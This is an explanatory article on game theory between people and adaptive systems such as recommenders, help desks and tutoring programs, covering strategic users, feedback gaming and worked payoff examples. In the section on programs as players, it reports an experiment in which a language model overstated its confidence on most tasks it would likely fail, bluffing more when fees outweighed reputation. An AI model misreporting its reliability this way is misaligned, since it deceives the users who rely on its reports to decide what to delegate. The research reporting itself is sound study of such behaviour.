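# Game theory of strategic behaviour between people and adaptive AI systems

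## What makes an interaction between a person and an AI system a game?

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. Researchers now apply it to people's dealings with adaptive systems, which are programs whose later behaviour depends on what users did earlier. Examples include a video service that recommends more of whatever a viewer watched to the end, a tutoring program that offers a hint after two wrong answers, and a chatbot whose makers train it on users' ratings. Some of these programs follow a fixed rule and others keep learning, but in every case a click, an answer or a rating has an immediate effect and also affects what the system does later. A user who notices this can choose an action for its later effect.

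An interaction is a game, rather than an ordinary decision, when at least one party can do its best only by anticipating how another will respond. This definition comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, which contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's path depends on its mass, the slope and the force of the kick, but a person may dodge or kick back, depending on what they expect the kicker to do next. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) apply the idea to software in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. People constantly adapt to their surroundings, so when those surroundings include a machine that also adapts, the person and the machine are playing a game.

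Not everyone agrees on what counts as a game. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) treats a user who steers a recommender whose policy is fixed as planning, much as a traveller plans around a timetable, rather than playing a game. It expects most users simply to pick the item they like best. But the designer of a fixed policy can be seen as a player who moved first, since designers usually choose a policy with a guess about how people will use it.

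### The parts of a game

A description of a game must specify who the players are, what each can do, what each knows when acting, and how good every outcome is for each of them. A payoff is a number that reflects how desirable an outcome is to a player "for whatever reason" (Turocy and von Stengel, *Game Theory*, 2003), so it can represent money, time saved or correct answers.

A strategy is a rule that says what a player does in each situation it can observe. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) uses this idea to distinguish naive users from strategic ones. A naive user responds to each recommended item according to how much they like it. A strategic user has a belief about how the algorithm works and picks the strategy with the highest total payoff over many steps, which may mean skipping a video they would have enjoyed.

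Whether players move in sequence or at the same time depends more on what they know than on when they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if one firm settles its marketing plan months before a rival but the rival never learns of it, the two have in effect moved at the same time. Similarly, a user's habit, however old, can influence an adaptive system only if it leaves a trace in the data.

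The remaining tools are ways of predicting play. Write u(a, b) for the user's payoff when the user plays strategy a and the system plays strategy b, and v(a, b) for the system's payoff. Then a is a best response to b if no other strategy would give the user a higher payoff against b. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees the commitment and plays a best response. A user who leads therefore chooses the a that maximizes u(a, b), where b is the system's best response to a.

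### A worked example: trust or discount

The following small game is invented. A company's help desk uses a program to sort requests by the urgency that users report. A user can report honestly or exaggerate. The system can trust reports, acting on them as they stand, or discount them, marking every report down. Each cell gives the user's payoff first and the system's second.

| | System trusts | System discounts |
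|---|---|---|
| **User reports honestly** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **User exaggerates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The user gets a higher payoff by exaggerating whatever the system does, with 4 rather than 3 if the system trusts and 2 rather than 1 if it discounts. The system does better to trust an honest user (3 rather than 2) and to discount an exaggerating one (2 rather than 1). So the user exaggerates, the system discounts, and both get 2. This is the only Nash equilibrium. Both would do better, with 3 each, if the user were honest and the system trusted the user, but the user could then get 4 by exaggerating. Turocy and von Stengel describe a game with the same structure between an internet provider and a customer who cannot verify the quality of service in advance. Adding one to every payoff in their game gives the table above.

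Leading does not help the system. Users exaggerate whether its operator commits it to trust or to discount. The system gets 1 if it trusts, 2 if it discounts, and between 1 and 2 if it mixes the two policies.

A user who leads does much better. If the user commits to honesty, the system's best response is to trust, and both sides get 3. But committing is difficult. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) analyses a game with the same structure and stresses that merely stating an intention achieves nothing, because the speaker would always want to back out and the listener can foresee this. A single help-desk user has few ways to make a binding commitment. Users as a population come closer to making one, because a program that uses old tickets to estimate how often "urgent" was true responds to a frequency that no single user can change on the spot. Which side leads can also depend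 on which updates faster.

The user can do better than commit to complete honesty, however. Let q be the share of reports that are honest. Trusting gives the system 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q, while discounting gives it 2 whatever q is, so trust is worthwhile once q reaches one half. As long as the system trusts, the user gets 3q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − q, which falls as honesty rises. The user therefore wants just enough honesty to keep the system trusting. At q = ½ the user gets 3.5 and the system gets 2, which is no more than the system got in the Nash equilibrium. This works only if the system can observe q but can't tell which reports are honest. If it could tell, it would trust the honest half and discount the rest, and the user would average 2.5.

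The figure of 3.5 also depends on how the system breaks a tie. At q = ½ the system is indifferent, and the calculation assumes that it trusts; if it discounted instead, the user would get 1.5. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that this problem is typical of commitments that involve randomising. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment for the leader (here, the user) either involves no randomising and is stable, or involves randomising and leaves the follower with an equally good reply that hurts the leader. Conitzer avoids the tie by making the user honest slightly more often. At 51 per cent honesty the system strictly prefers to trust, and the user still gets 3.49. The user is still exposed to small errors, though, because a system that discounts by mistake loses only 0.02 while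 the user loses 2.

Such errors are to be expected. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, observe that neither people nor language models best-respond exactly, and propose a looser equilibrium in which players may fall short of their best action by a limited amount. An older rule still fitted better in the human-AI games they constructed. Under that rule, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected payoff), so a larger β makes the player more likely to choose the better option. Suppose the help-desk system behaves this way with β = 5, again a made-up value. The user who is honest 51 per cent of the time now averages only about 2.5, because the system's two options have nearly equal expected payoffs and it chooses between them almost at random. Complete honesty brings 2.99, and honesty three quarters of the time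 brings 3.10. Some exaggeration is still better for the user than complete honesty, but the user has to exaggerate much less than before and leave the system a real reason to trust.

The game so far is one-shot. In a repeated game, the same players meet again and can base each move on earlier ones, so cooperation can survive if the fear of later punishment outweighs the gain from cheating now. Suppose the system trusts the user until it catches an exaggeration, then discounts the user's claims in every later round, and the user values each round at a fraction δ of the one before. Staying honest brings the user 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Exaggerating once brings 4 immediately and 2 in every later round, worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. The user does at least as well by staying honest when δ is at least one half.

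That sum assumes that exaggerations are discovered. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a case where they may not be, with the roles reversed. The program reports how confident it is of doing a task, and the user decides whether to delegate it. She sees whether the program succeeds only if she delegates, and even then a failure may be bad luck. In the paper's two-period model, honest reporting is never an equilibrium, because users who believed every report would blame each failure on chance, and the program would lose nothing by bluffing.

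### When a program counts as a player

The example assigns payoffs to the help-desk program, but a real program's payoffs can come from different sources. Sometimes a designer writes the objective down. In the experiments of Chasnov and colleagues, the machine had a cost function, ½m² − hm + h², where h was the person's action and m was the machine's. One version of the program kept adjusting m in whatever direction lowered the cost.

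In other systems, the designer sets a target and training produces the behaviour that pursues it. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), as summarised in AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020), give the example of a recommender that selects videos to maximise the expected click rate. Its reward depends on what users do, so some of their choices give it more reward than others. When language models are trained on human ratings, even the target can drift from what anyone intended. Arghal and colleagues observe that an objective such as keeping users engaged need not be malicious or explicitly designed.

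The objective may instead belong to the firm that runs the program. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the providers of AI advice as the players and their clients as people who follow instructions. This change can reverse a prediction. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, each side loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone cooperator loses 5 and the defector loses nothing. People who choose independently defect. But if one provider advises 90 per cent of the people in both roles, its clients mostly play each other, and in the only equilibrium it tells them all to cooperate. A rival that advises the other 10 per cent tells its clients to defect and has a lower average loss, 0.4 against 2.3.

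An obvious objection is that a program has no goals, so calling it a player is a figure of speech. A survey, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a language model's wants and beliefs are hard to infer in practice, because both are uncertain and the same behaviour fits many combinations of them. With a dog, an observer can guess that it wants food and infer from its behaviour what it believes. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go furthest, concluding that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. For example, a mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese,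 any cheese, or cheese tomorrow, and its movements may not show which.

Nearly all of this is compatible with game theory, which requires only a good fit. Many theorists follow the economist Paul Samuelson, who took utility to mean whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this reading, the theory applies to a bee or a firm as readily as to a person, and a "choice" requires only an available alternative, not deliberation. The analysis therefore requires behaviour that responds systematically to an objective, but not an inner life.

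A system can affect an outcome without being a player in a game. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat alone is not one either, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. By the same reasoning, a training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not. For many adaptive systems, then, the player is the program plus whoever or whatever keeps updating it.

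Language models blur that boundary, since a prompt can describe new consequences to a model whose weights no longer change. Arghal and colleagues placed one in their confidence game and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail, and it bluffed more once the immediate fee weighed heavily enough against its future reputation. In 95 per cent of cases it chose the report that was worth more by its own stated estimates, although those estimates understated the user's willingness to delegate. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model move through grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the maze did not significantly change its performance, and its moves broadly matched a rough map that the researchers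 decoded from its internal activations. But it went off course to pick up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Because both experiments gave the model its objective, they are good evidence that such a model can respond systematically to an objective, imperfectly and with some wrong beliefs, but poor evidence that it has one of its own.

### Gaming, adapting and signalling

Someone who exaggerates urgency at the help desk is gaming feedback. Gaming feedback means choosing inputs, ratings or requests for their effect on the other side's response, contrary to the feedback channel's purpose. For example, a customer who enjoyed a delivered meal might report it as cold because the app refunds complaints automatically. The definition applies to both sides, so a program that inflates its confidence to win a task is also gaming feedback.

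People can also respond to an AI system honestly, by changing the facts it is meant to measure. A lender's model that penalises debt may lead one applicant to pay off a debt, which makes them a safer borrower, and another to hide it, which changes only their score. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) builds a theory of classification around this difference between improving and gaming. A decision system that treats everyone who responds to it as gaming it will reject people who did what it was supposed to encourage.

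People can send strategic signals to help an AI system as well as to game it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a viewer who enjoys a few untypical comedy videos but avoids clicking on them, because the clicks would mislead the recommender about their taste. In that model, both the viewer and the platform get higher payoffs than if the viewer had clicked naively. Whether a strategic signal is helpful or gaming depends on whether it serves the purpose of the feedback channel, and people can disagree about that purpose. If a platform collects clicks to learn what viewers like, this viewer is helping it. If it collects them to lengthen viewing time, a viewer who holds back clicks to spend fewer evenings on the site is gaming the feedback from the platform's point of view, but using it sensibly from their own.

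## Do users change their behaviour to shape what a recommender shows them?

Recommender systems usually treat behaviour as evidence of taste. If a user watches a video to the end, the system treats this as a sign that they liked it and would have watched it whichever recommender had suggested it. This can be wrong when users act strategically, choosing what to watch partly to influence later recommendations. One experiment and several surveys indicate that people do adapt their behaviour to how they believe a recommender will use it, although nobody has a good estimate of how many do. Theorists have also worked out who would gain from this and who would lose.

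### Planning beyond the current item

The experiment relies on the distinction between naive and strategic users, for which *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* gives a simple model. In each of T rounds, the recommender shows an item Z, and the user responds with a behaviour B, such as watching, skipping or pressing "like", and receives a payoff U(Z, B). The naive user maximises U in the current round, while the strategic user maximises the expected total of U over all T rounds, given a possibly mistaken belief about the algorithm. If T is 1, the two kinds of user behave identically.

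In the paper's example, a user would enjoy a cat video but expects that watching it will fill the feed with cats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the video is worth 1, each item in a mixed feed is worth 0.5 on average, and each item in an all-cat feed is worth 0.2. Over ten rounds, watching brings 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and skipping brings 0 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, so a strategic user skips the video. A user who plans over only four rounds watches it (1.6 against 1.5), while one who plans over five skips it (1.8 against 2).

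The choice also depends on what the user believes about the algorithm. A user who thinks it counts only likes can watch the video without liking it and expects to get 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. A user who sees only a one-in-four chance that watching will fill the feed with cats expects to lose 0.25 × 9 × 0.3, or about 0.7, by watching. The video is worth 1, so this user also watches it.

Strategic behaviour is hard to detect directly because nobody can observe a user's true payoffs. But a naive user should behave the same way regardless of how the algorithm works or how long the interaction will last. An experimenter can therefore change what people believe about each of these, keep everything else the same, and see whether their behaviour changes.

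### The music-player experiment

The researchers, from MIT and Columbia University, built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 with extreme behaviour.

Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions. The music player chose songs at random from a bank of 196 chart songs, regardless of what the listener did. On a real platform, a change in behaviour changes the feed, which changes behaviour again. The random selection kept this feedback loop out of the data.

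The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend new music to them at the end, which in effect lengthened their time horizon. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Then, before the second session, they told a third of all participants that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song. They told the remaining third nothing about the algorithm and asked them to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify.

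| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player | Average listening time per song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of recommendations, against no promise | 3.6 more | 3.0 more | 6.9 more | about 18 per cent shorter |
| "Likes count", against no information | 2.9 more | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
| "Listening time counts", against no information | 3.0 fewer | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

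Participants who were told that likes counted pressed like or dislike on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time counted. That is a ratio of about 1.8, slightly below the 1.9 in the paper's abstract. The researchers had also expected people in the listening-time group to stay longer on favourites and cut other songs short, making their listening times vary more. Their times did vary more, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

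Promising people recommendations made them sort through songs faster and rate more of them. They apparently gave up some listening to get better suggestions later. This fits the model of a strategic user, but it doesn't show that anyone misreported their tastes, because people can give more feedback honestly.

If people used information about the algorithm to improve their own recommendations, the information should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no significant interaction between information and expectation. They suggest that people carry over habits from real music services and already assume that likes are the best way to influence an algorithm. That may be right, but it would make the information effect alone weak evidence of planning. People who expected no personal recommendations apparently adjusted their likes too, perhaps out of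 habit or to make themselves understood.

Another possibility is that participants guessed what the experimenters wanted and did it. The researchers offer three arguments against this. First, each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, and the promise of recommendations affected every measure even though it gave no hint about which actions mattered. Second, participants changed behaviour that their instructions had not mentioned. For example, the listening-time group gave fewer likes. Third, age groups responded differently. The promise led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more rapid skips, while older participants made 1.3 more and instead added more likes and other clicks.

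The argument based on the promise is the most convincing. Someone eager to please could easily take "listening time counts" to mean that likes no longer counted. Differences by age were statistically significant for rapid skips but not for likes or other clicks.

Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether, outside the study, they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47 per cent clearly described strategising, 28 per cent did not, and 25 per cent gave unclear answers. One person had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others kept separate accounts or opened links in a private browser window so that a passing interest would not affect their feed. The percentages are rough, because the question suggested examples of strategising and because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate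 sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points in the share it counted as strategic.

In *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, a short account of the study on the recruiting firm's website, Cen calls the behaviour "both widespread and often deliberate". The experiment supports "deliberate" better than "widespread". Its effects were not confined to the most active participants, but they are differences between group averages, so they don't show how many individuals were strategic. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* had predicted that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". The experiment is good evidence that such behaviour exists, but it doesn't establish how limited it is.

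A laboratory study with a single music player leaves other questions open. Participants read a description of the algorithm, whereas users of real platforms have to work out how it behaves from experience and may get it wrong. Choosing songs for ten minutes also has lower stakes than reading news or looking for work. Because the songs did not change with participants' behaviour, the experiment could not test whether strategising during a session improves the recommendations people get.

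Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, asked 100 TikTok users in the United States whether they did anything to curate their feeds, and around 60 per cent said yes. Some watched videos in categories they wanted to see more of, and others relied on likes and follows. A few hid whole interests from the app. One was interested in religion but preferred to pursue it somewhere less frivolous. About 30 per cent said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing.

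### Who pays when users exaggerate?

If users do strategise, this can do harm even when the platform's interests match theirs. Haupt and colleagues find this in a model with a population of users. But in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, which models a single user, a platform with exactly the same payoffs as the user never does worse when the user is strategic, provided the platform's algorithm stays fixed.

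Their model concerns the cold start, the period when a platform knows little about a new user and shows a bit of everything. The platform first commits to a rule that turns viewing records into recommendations. New users, who know the rule, then decide what to watch during the cold start. Afterwards, the platform serves each user one type of content. Chance affects what each user sees and watches, so a record is only a noisy signal of taste.

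In an invented example, a platform offers three types of video. Everybody likes comedy, only the majority likes football, and only a minority likes films about railways. The platform gives a railway feed to anyone who has watched a railway film or has watched nothing, because users in the majority have more to enjoy and so seldom watch nothing. Everyone else gets a football feed. A railway fan is offered a comedy worth 1 and has a 60 per cent chance of also coming across a railway film. The railway feed is worth 4 to this user and the football feed is worth nothing. Watching the comedy is worth 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 on average, while skipping it guarantees the railway feed, worth 4. (The pleasure of the railway film itself is the same either way.) The fan therefore skips a comedy they would have enjoyed, to avoid the risk of being given the football feed.

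The same thing happens in the equilibrium that Haupt and colleagues describe. Majority users watch what they like, while minority users avoid mainstream content altogether and watch every niche item they come across, including those they dislike. Minority users therefore behave more stereotypically than their real tastes would suggest. The claim that they watch niche items they dislike is less secure, because under the rule in the paper's example, a user with no majority or mainstream viewing gets niche content anyway and gains nothing by watching those items. The survey is better evidence for this claim, since several respondents said they engaged with videos they did not much like to get more of the same type.

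Exaggeration also hurts other members of the group. When railway fans watch only railway films, the platform learns to treat this as typical of railway fans. A fan who also watches comedies then becomes harder to recognise and has more reason to exaggerate too. The paper proves that, with two groups, any member of a group that distorts its viewing would do at least as well if the other members behaved honestly.

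A platform could avoid some of this by anticipating it. If it knew the true distribution of tastes and chose its recommendation rule with strategic users in mind, total welfare would be at least as high as if it assumed that behaviour simply reflected tastes. But platforms rarely have data unaffected by strategic behaviour. A simpler remedy is to promise that mainstream viewing won't affect recommendations, so that railway fans can watch comedies without worrying about what they'll be shown next. The platform then has less evidence about who likes what, and some users may get worse recommendations later.

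### Boosting content for other people

Users can also try to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence somebody else's feed. Some users organise campaigns to do this. On TikTok, for example, readers have encouraged one another to engage with books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

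Such campaigns can work because many recommenders predict one user's tastes from the ratings of others, a method called collaborative filtering. The ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The platform observes only some of them, so it looks for a few broad patterns and uses these to fill the gaps. In the model of Fedorova and colleagues, the platform keeps a pattern only if its strength (measured by its singular value) exceeds a limit, which reflects how much exploration the platform can do. A small group with unusual tastes produces a weak pattern. If the platform drops that pattern, members of the group get popular items that they don't want.

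An invented example shows how a boost can help. Suppose 100 readers rate a popular book 5, four readers rate a niche book 5, and every other rating is 0. The popular pattern has a strength of 5 × √100 = 50 and the niche pattern 5 × √4 = 10. If the limit is 20, the platform drops the niche pattern and recommends the popular book to everyone. Now suppose 50 of the majority readers give the niche book a 4. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 20.5, so the platform keeps it and the four niche readers get their book. Those 50 readers still get the popular book because they rated it higher.

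More boosters would not necessarily help. If all 100 majority readers joined in, the ratings for the two books would become so similar that the platform could describe nearly all of them with a single pattern. The strength of the second pattern would be only about 7.8, and the platform would again recommend the popular book to the niche readers.

The paper proves conditions under which a boost is sure to improve some users' recommendations without making anyone else's worse. They require the boost to be large enough to lift the niche pattern over the limit, but smaller than the rating each majority user gives their own favourite. If it is larger, the platform may mistake boosters for niche users. A boost can also succeed without meeting these conditions, as in the example above. To choose a boost that meets them, the group would need at least rough estimates of its members' tastes and the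 platform's limit.

In this model, boosting benefits the platform too, although campaigners often see it as a protest against the platform. If the platform aims for accuracy, it gains because more people get what they like. If it aims for engagement, it gains from the extra ratings, which in the example add up to 50 × 4 = 200 points. The engagement result follows almost directly from counting every rating as engagement and assuming that boosters use the rest of the site as before.

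Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with reading records from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books published in 2015, then trained three more versions on altered records. In the altered records, 80 per cent of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books had also shelved niche books by chosen authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. The simulation suggests that boosting can work outside the conditions of the theorem, but few real campaigns could recruit 80 per cent of mainstream readers.

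### Users who want one thing and watch another

The users described so far know what they want and act on it, but many people spend an hour on videos they would rather not have started. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models such a user as two processes, which psychologists call "system 1" and "system 2". The deliberate system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive system 1 decides for how long. The recommender maximises engagement, so it favours the items that people spend longest on.

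One of the paper's examples is a user who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose a calm track leads to 10 minutes of listening on average and one of the singer's songs leads to 40. If the user accepts whatever the app plays, the app will keep playing the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the app, the user has to accept the singer's songs less than a quarter of the time, so that they yield under 10 minutes on average. Each time the user refuses one, they miss a song they would still have enjoyed somewhat.

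Refusing recommendations in order to change them is worthwhile only for a user who looks far enough ahead. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a calm track is worth 3 to the user and a track by the singer is worth 2, and that the app recommends the singer until the user has refused three times, then switches to calm music. A user who never refuses gets 2T over T rounds. One who refuses three times gets nothing for those rounds and 3 in each later round, for a total of 3(T − 3), which is larger only when T exceeds 9. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon of this kind and calls it the burden of alignment. Users who plan beyond it can steer the algorithm towards their interests, while the others end up serving the algorithm's objective.

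The horizon also depends on other users. When the app has little data about someone, it relies on data about the population. If most listeners are happy with the singer, a person who wants calm music has to do more to show that their taste differs.

A small costly signal can reduce the burden. Shirali considers a button that lets users express strong disinterest without refusing the item. Pressing it takes a little effort and brings no benefit of its own. Suppose a press lowers the user's payoff by 0.5 and the app treats it like a refusal. The user now gets 1.5 instead of nothing in each of the first three rounds, for a total of 4.5 + 3(T − 3), and steering leaves the user better off from the fifth round instead of the tenth.

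The model assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves and that it responds optimally, which leaves out the slow, error-prone learning of real systems. Its logic also applies beyond music. For example, an engineer who wants a quick answer from a chatbot that charges per call has the same problem if longer conversations earn the provider more.

### Why the data mislead the platform

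Strategic behaviour makes it harder for a platform to predict how a new algorithm would perform. Platforms often make these predictions from existing data, which works if users are naive, meaning that they respond to an item the same way whichever algorithm shows it. Strategic users respond partly to the algorithm itself, so their behaviour may change when the platform changes the algorithm.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* proves that the resulting prediction can even point in the wrong direction. In an invented example, a platform has ten horror films and ten comedies, and sorts users into horror fans, comedy fans and people who like both. One user likes six of the horror films and five of the comedies. If they click on everything they like, they get a mixed feed and enjoy 55 per cent of it. If they click only on horror, they get a horror feed and enjoy 60 per cent of it.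 They therefore ignore comedies, and the platform records them as a horror fan.

The platform then considers hiding violent or offensive titles. The new rule would remove five horror films that this user likes and four comedies that they dislike. From its records, the platform expects the user to click on only one of the five remaining horror films, which would cut the share they click on from 60 to 20 per cent. In fact the user would switch to clicking only on comedies, get a comedy feed and enjoy five of the six that remain, or 83 per cent. The platform would reject a change that would benefit both sides, because its records contain no evidence of the user's taste for comedy.

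A more flexible model of users would not necessarily solve this. The paper shows that the error can be close to the largest possible even when the platform's set of user models is fine-grained enough to describe almost any behaviour, and even when the new algorithm is very close to the old one. Two strategies may be almost equally good for a user, so a slight change in the algorithm can make the user switch, abruptly changing their recorded behaviour. This can happen for some payoffs and some new algorithms, but the result doesn't establish how often real platforms make such errors.

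A richer set of user models can even reduce the platform's payoff. Suppose a user has been passing as an ordinary horror fan. The platform then adds a category for people who watch only certain horror films, and gives them a feed that this user likes less. The user can no longer pass as an ordinary horror fan, and may switch to a strategy that produces fewer clicks.

The music-player experiment is a direct but modest demonstration of the underlying problem. The player drew everyone's songs from the same bank in the same way, yet the number of likes and dislikes nearly doubled depending on which signal people thought the algorithm was using. If a platform saw such a rise after introducing a new algorithm, users might be pressing the buttons more often to correct suggestions they liked less, but the platform might conclude that they preferred the new suggestions.

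Platforms sometimes look for signals that users are less likely to manipulate, such as how long they pause on a post while scrolling. But once users learn that pauses count, they can scroll strategically too. The same problem arises with any feedback whose purpose people can guess, including the ratings developers use to train language models.

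## How do students game the hints and feedback of tutoring programs?

A tutoring program collects feedback to find out what students still need to learn, so a student who only wants to finish has a reason to produce signs of progress without doing the work. These programs typically set problems one step at a time, mark each answer immediately and offer a series of hints, ending with a "bottom-out hint" that gives the answer. Some students click quickly through the hints to reach the answer, which researchers call "hint abuse". Others enter 1, 2, 3, 4, or tick every box, until the program accepts an answer. Both count as "gaming the system".

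Baker, in *Gaming the System*, traces the first report of this behaviour to 1973, when students worked on teletype machines. It became a research topic of its own after Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, measured it in five mathematics classes. Observers watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a short unit on scatterplots, using peripheral vision to observe one student at a time for 20 seconds. They saw gaming in only 3 per cent of observations, though 24 per cent of students did it at least once. Chatting about other things took up 11 per cent of the time, but its correlation with final test scores was −0.19 and not statistically significant, compared with −0.38 for gaming.

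Students who game may score lower because they know less to begin with. To check this, the researchers compared the eight who gamed most, who had averaged 8 per cent on a test before the lesson, with 24 students who started similarly low (7 per cent) and never gamed. The gamers finished with 44 per cent and the others with 68. The gap is large, but it rests on only eight gamers and is not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The researchers also did not assign students to game, so something else, such as giving up on mathematics, could have caused both the gaming and the low scores.

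### Detecting it

Classroom observers are expensive, so researchers usually look for gaming in a program's logs. In *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues used rules that other researchers had derived from expert judgements. The software cuts each log into 20-second clips and labels the actions by their timing. For example, an answer within five seconds counts as a guess, and spending three seconds or less on each hint counts as looking for the bottom-out hint. The software then searches for 13 patterns, such as three similar answers in a row with the first two wrong.

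The rules flagged 4.62 per cent of clips and 94 per cent of students at least once. The second figure is weak evidence of how many students gamed, because each student produced about 224 clips. Even if nobody had gamed, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per clip would have flagged about 89 per cent of students at least once. The rules also miss some gaming. Every pattern includes at least one wrong answer, so a student who clicks straight to the last hint and copies it correctly matches none of them.

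Estimates of how common gaming is vary by program. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008) report in *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* that between 10 and 40 per cent of students do it at least sometimes. Vanacore and colleagues found more gaming on multiple-choice and "check all that apply" questions than on questions that asked for a number. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which features of the software, such as abstract hints, explained up to 56 per cent of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics. If so, gaming depends heavily on the moves the designer makes available.

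### When copying is the best response

The designer of a tutoring program moves first, by fixing when hints appear and how the program updates its estimate of a student's skill. Students then respond. A common way of making the estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*. Let L be the current estimate of the probability that the student knows a skill, s the probability of a slip by someone who knows it, g the probability of a lucky guess by someone who doesn't, and t the probability of learning the skill on each problem. After a right answer, the estimate becomes

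L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g],

and after a wrong answer it becomes

L′ = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)].

In either case, the program then adds (1 − L′)t for what the student may have learned from the problem.

Suppose, with invented values, that L starts at 0.30, s is 0.1, g is 0.2, t is 0.1, and the program ends the lesson once L reaches 0.95. Three right answers in a row raise L to 0.69, 0.92 and 0.98, so a confident student who takes three minutes per problem finishes in nine minutes. A struggling student takes five minutes per problem, needs a hint on each of the first three and solves the next three alone. Copying from the bottom-out hint takes half a minute per problem.

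If the program counts an answer given after a hint as right, three copied answers raise L to 0.98. If it counts the answer as wrong, L falls to about 0.11 and stays there, and the copier has to continue until the problems run out or the teacher moves the class on. The table shows how many minutes each student needs, assuming this happens after 12 problems.

| | Answers after hints count as right | Answers after hints count as wrong |
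|---|---|---|
| **Confident student works** | 9 | 9 |
| **Struggling student works** | 15 | 30 |
| **Either student copies** | 1.5 | 6 |

If copying and honest work earn the same mark for finishing, copying is the best response unless the student values learning the skill more than the time saved. Under the lenient rule, copying saves the confident student 7.5 minutes and the struggling student 13.5. The strict rule cuts the confident student's saving to 3 minutes but raises the struggling student's to 24, because honest work takes that student twice as long as under the lenient rule. The strict rule keeps the program's estimate accurate but gives the weakest students more reason to game the program.

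This fits the classroom study, in which none of the eight heaviest gamers had scored above 17 per cent on the first test. But most students who started that low never gamed the tutor, so they presumably valued learning more, or didn't see the lesson as something to get through. Baker and colleagues also confirm that patient students can defeat the strict rule. Their tutor eventually ran out of new problems and repeated old ones, and teachers reported moving students on so that they wouldn't fall too far behind.

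### Corrupting the model of the learner

Programs often fit their models to the records of many students, so one student's gaming can affect how a program treats others. Liu and colleagues tested this by simulation. They took two sets of real records, from 1,709 middle-school students and 59 high-school students, and altered 5, 25 or 50 per cent of the data used to fit three kinds of model. They then measured how well each model predicted answers in unaltered records, using AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one.

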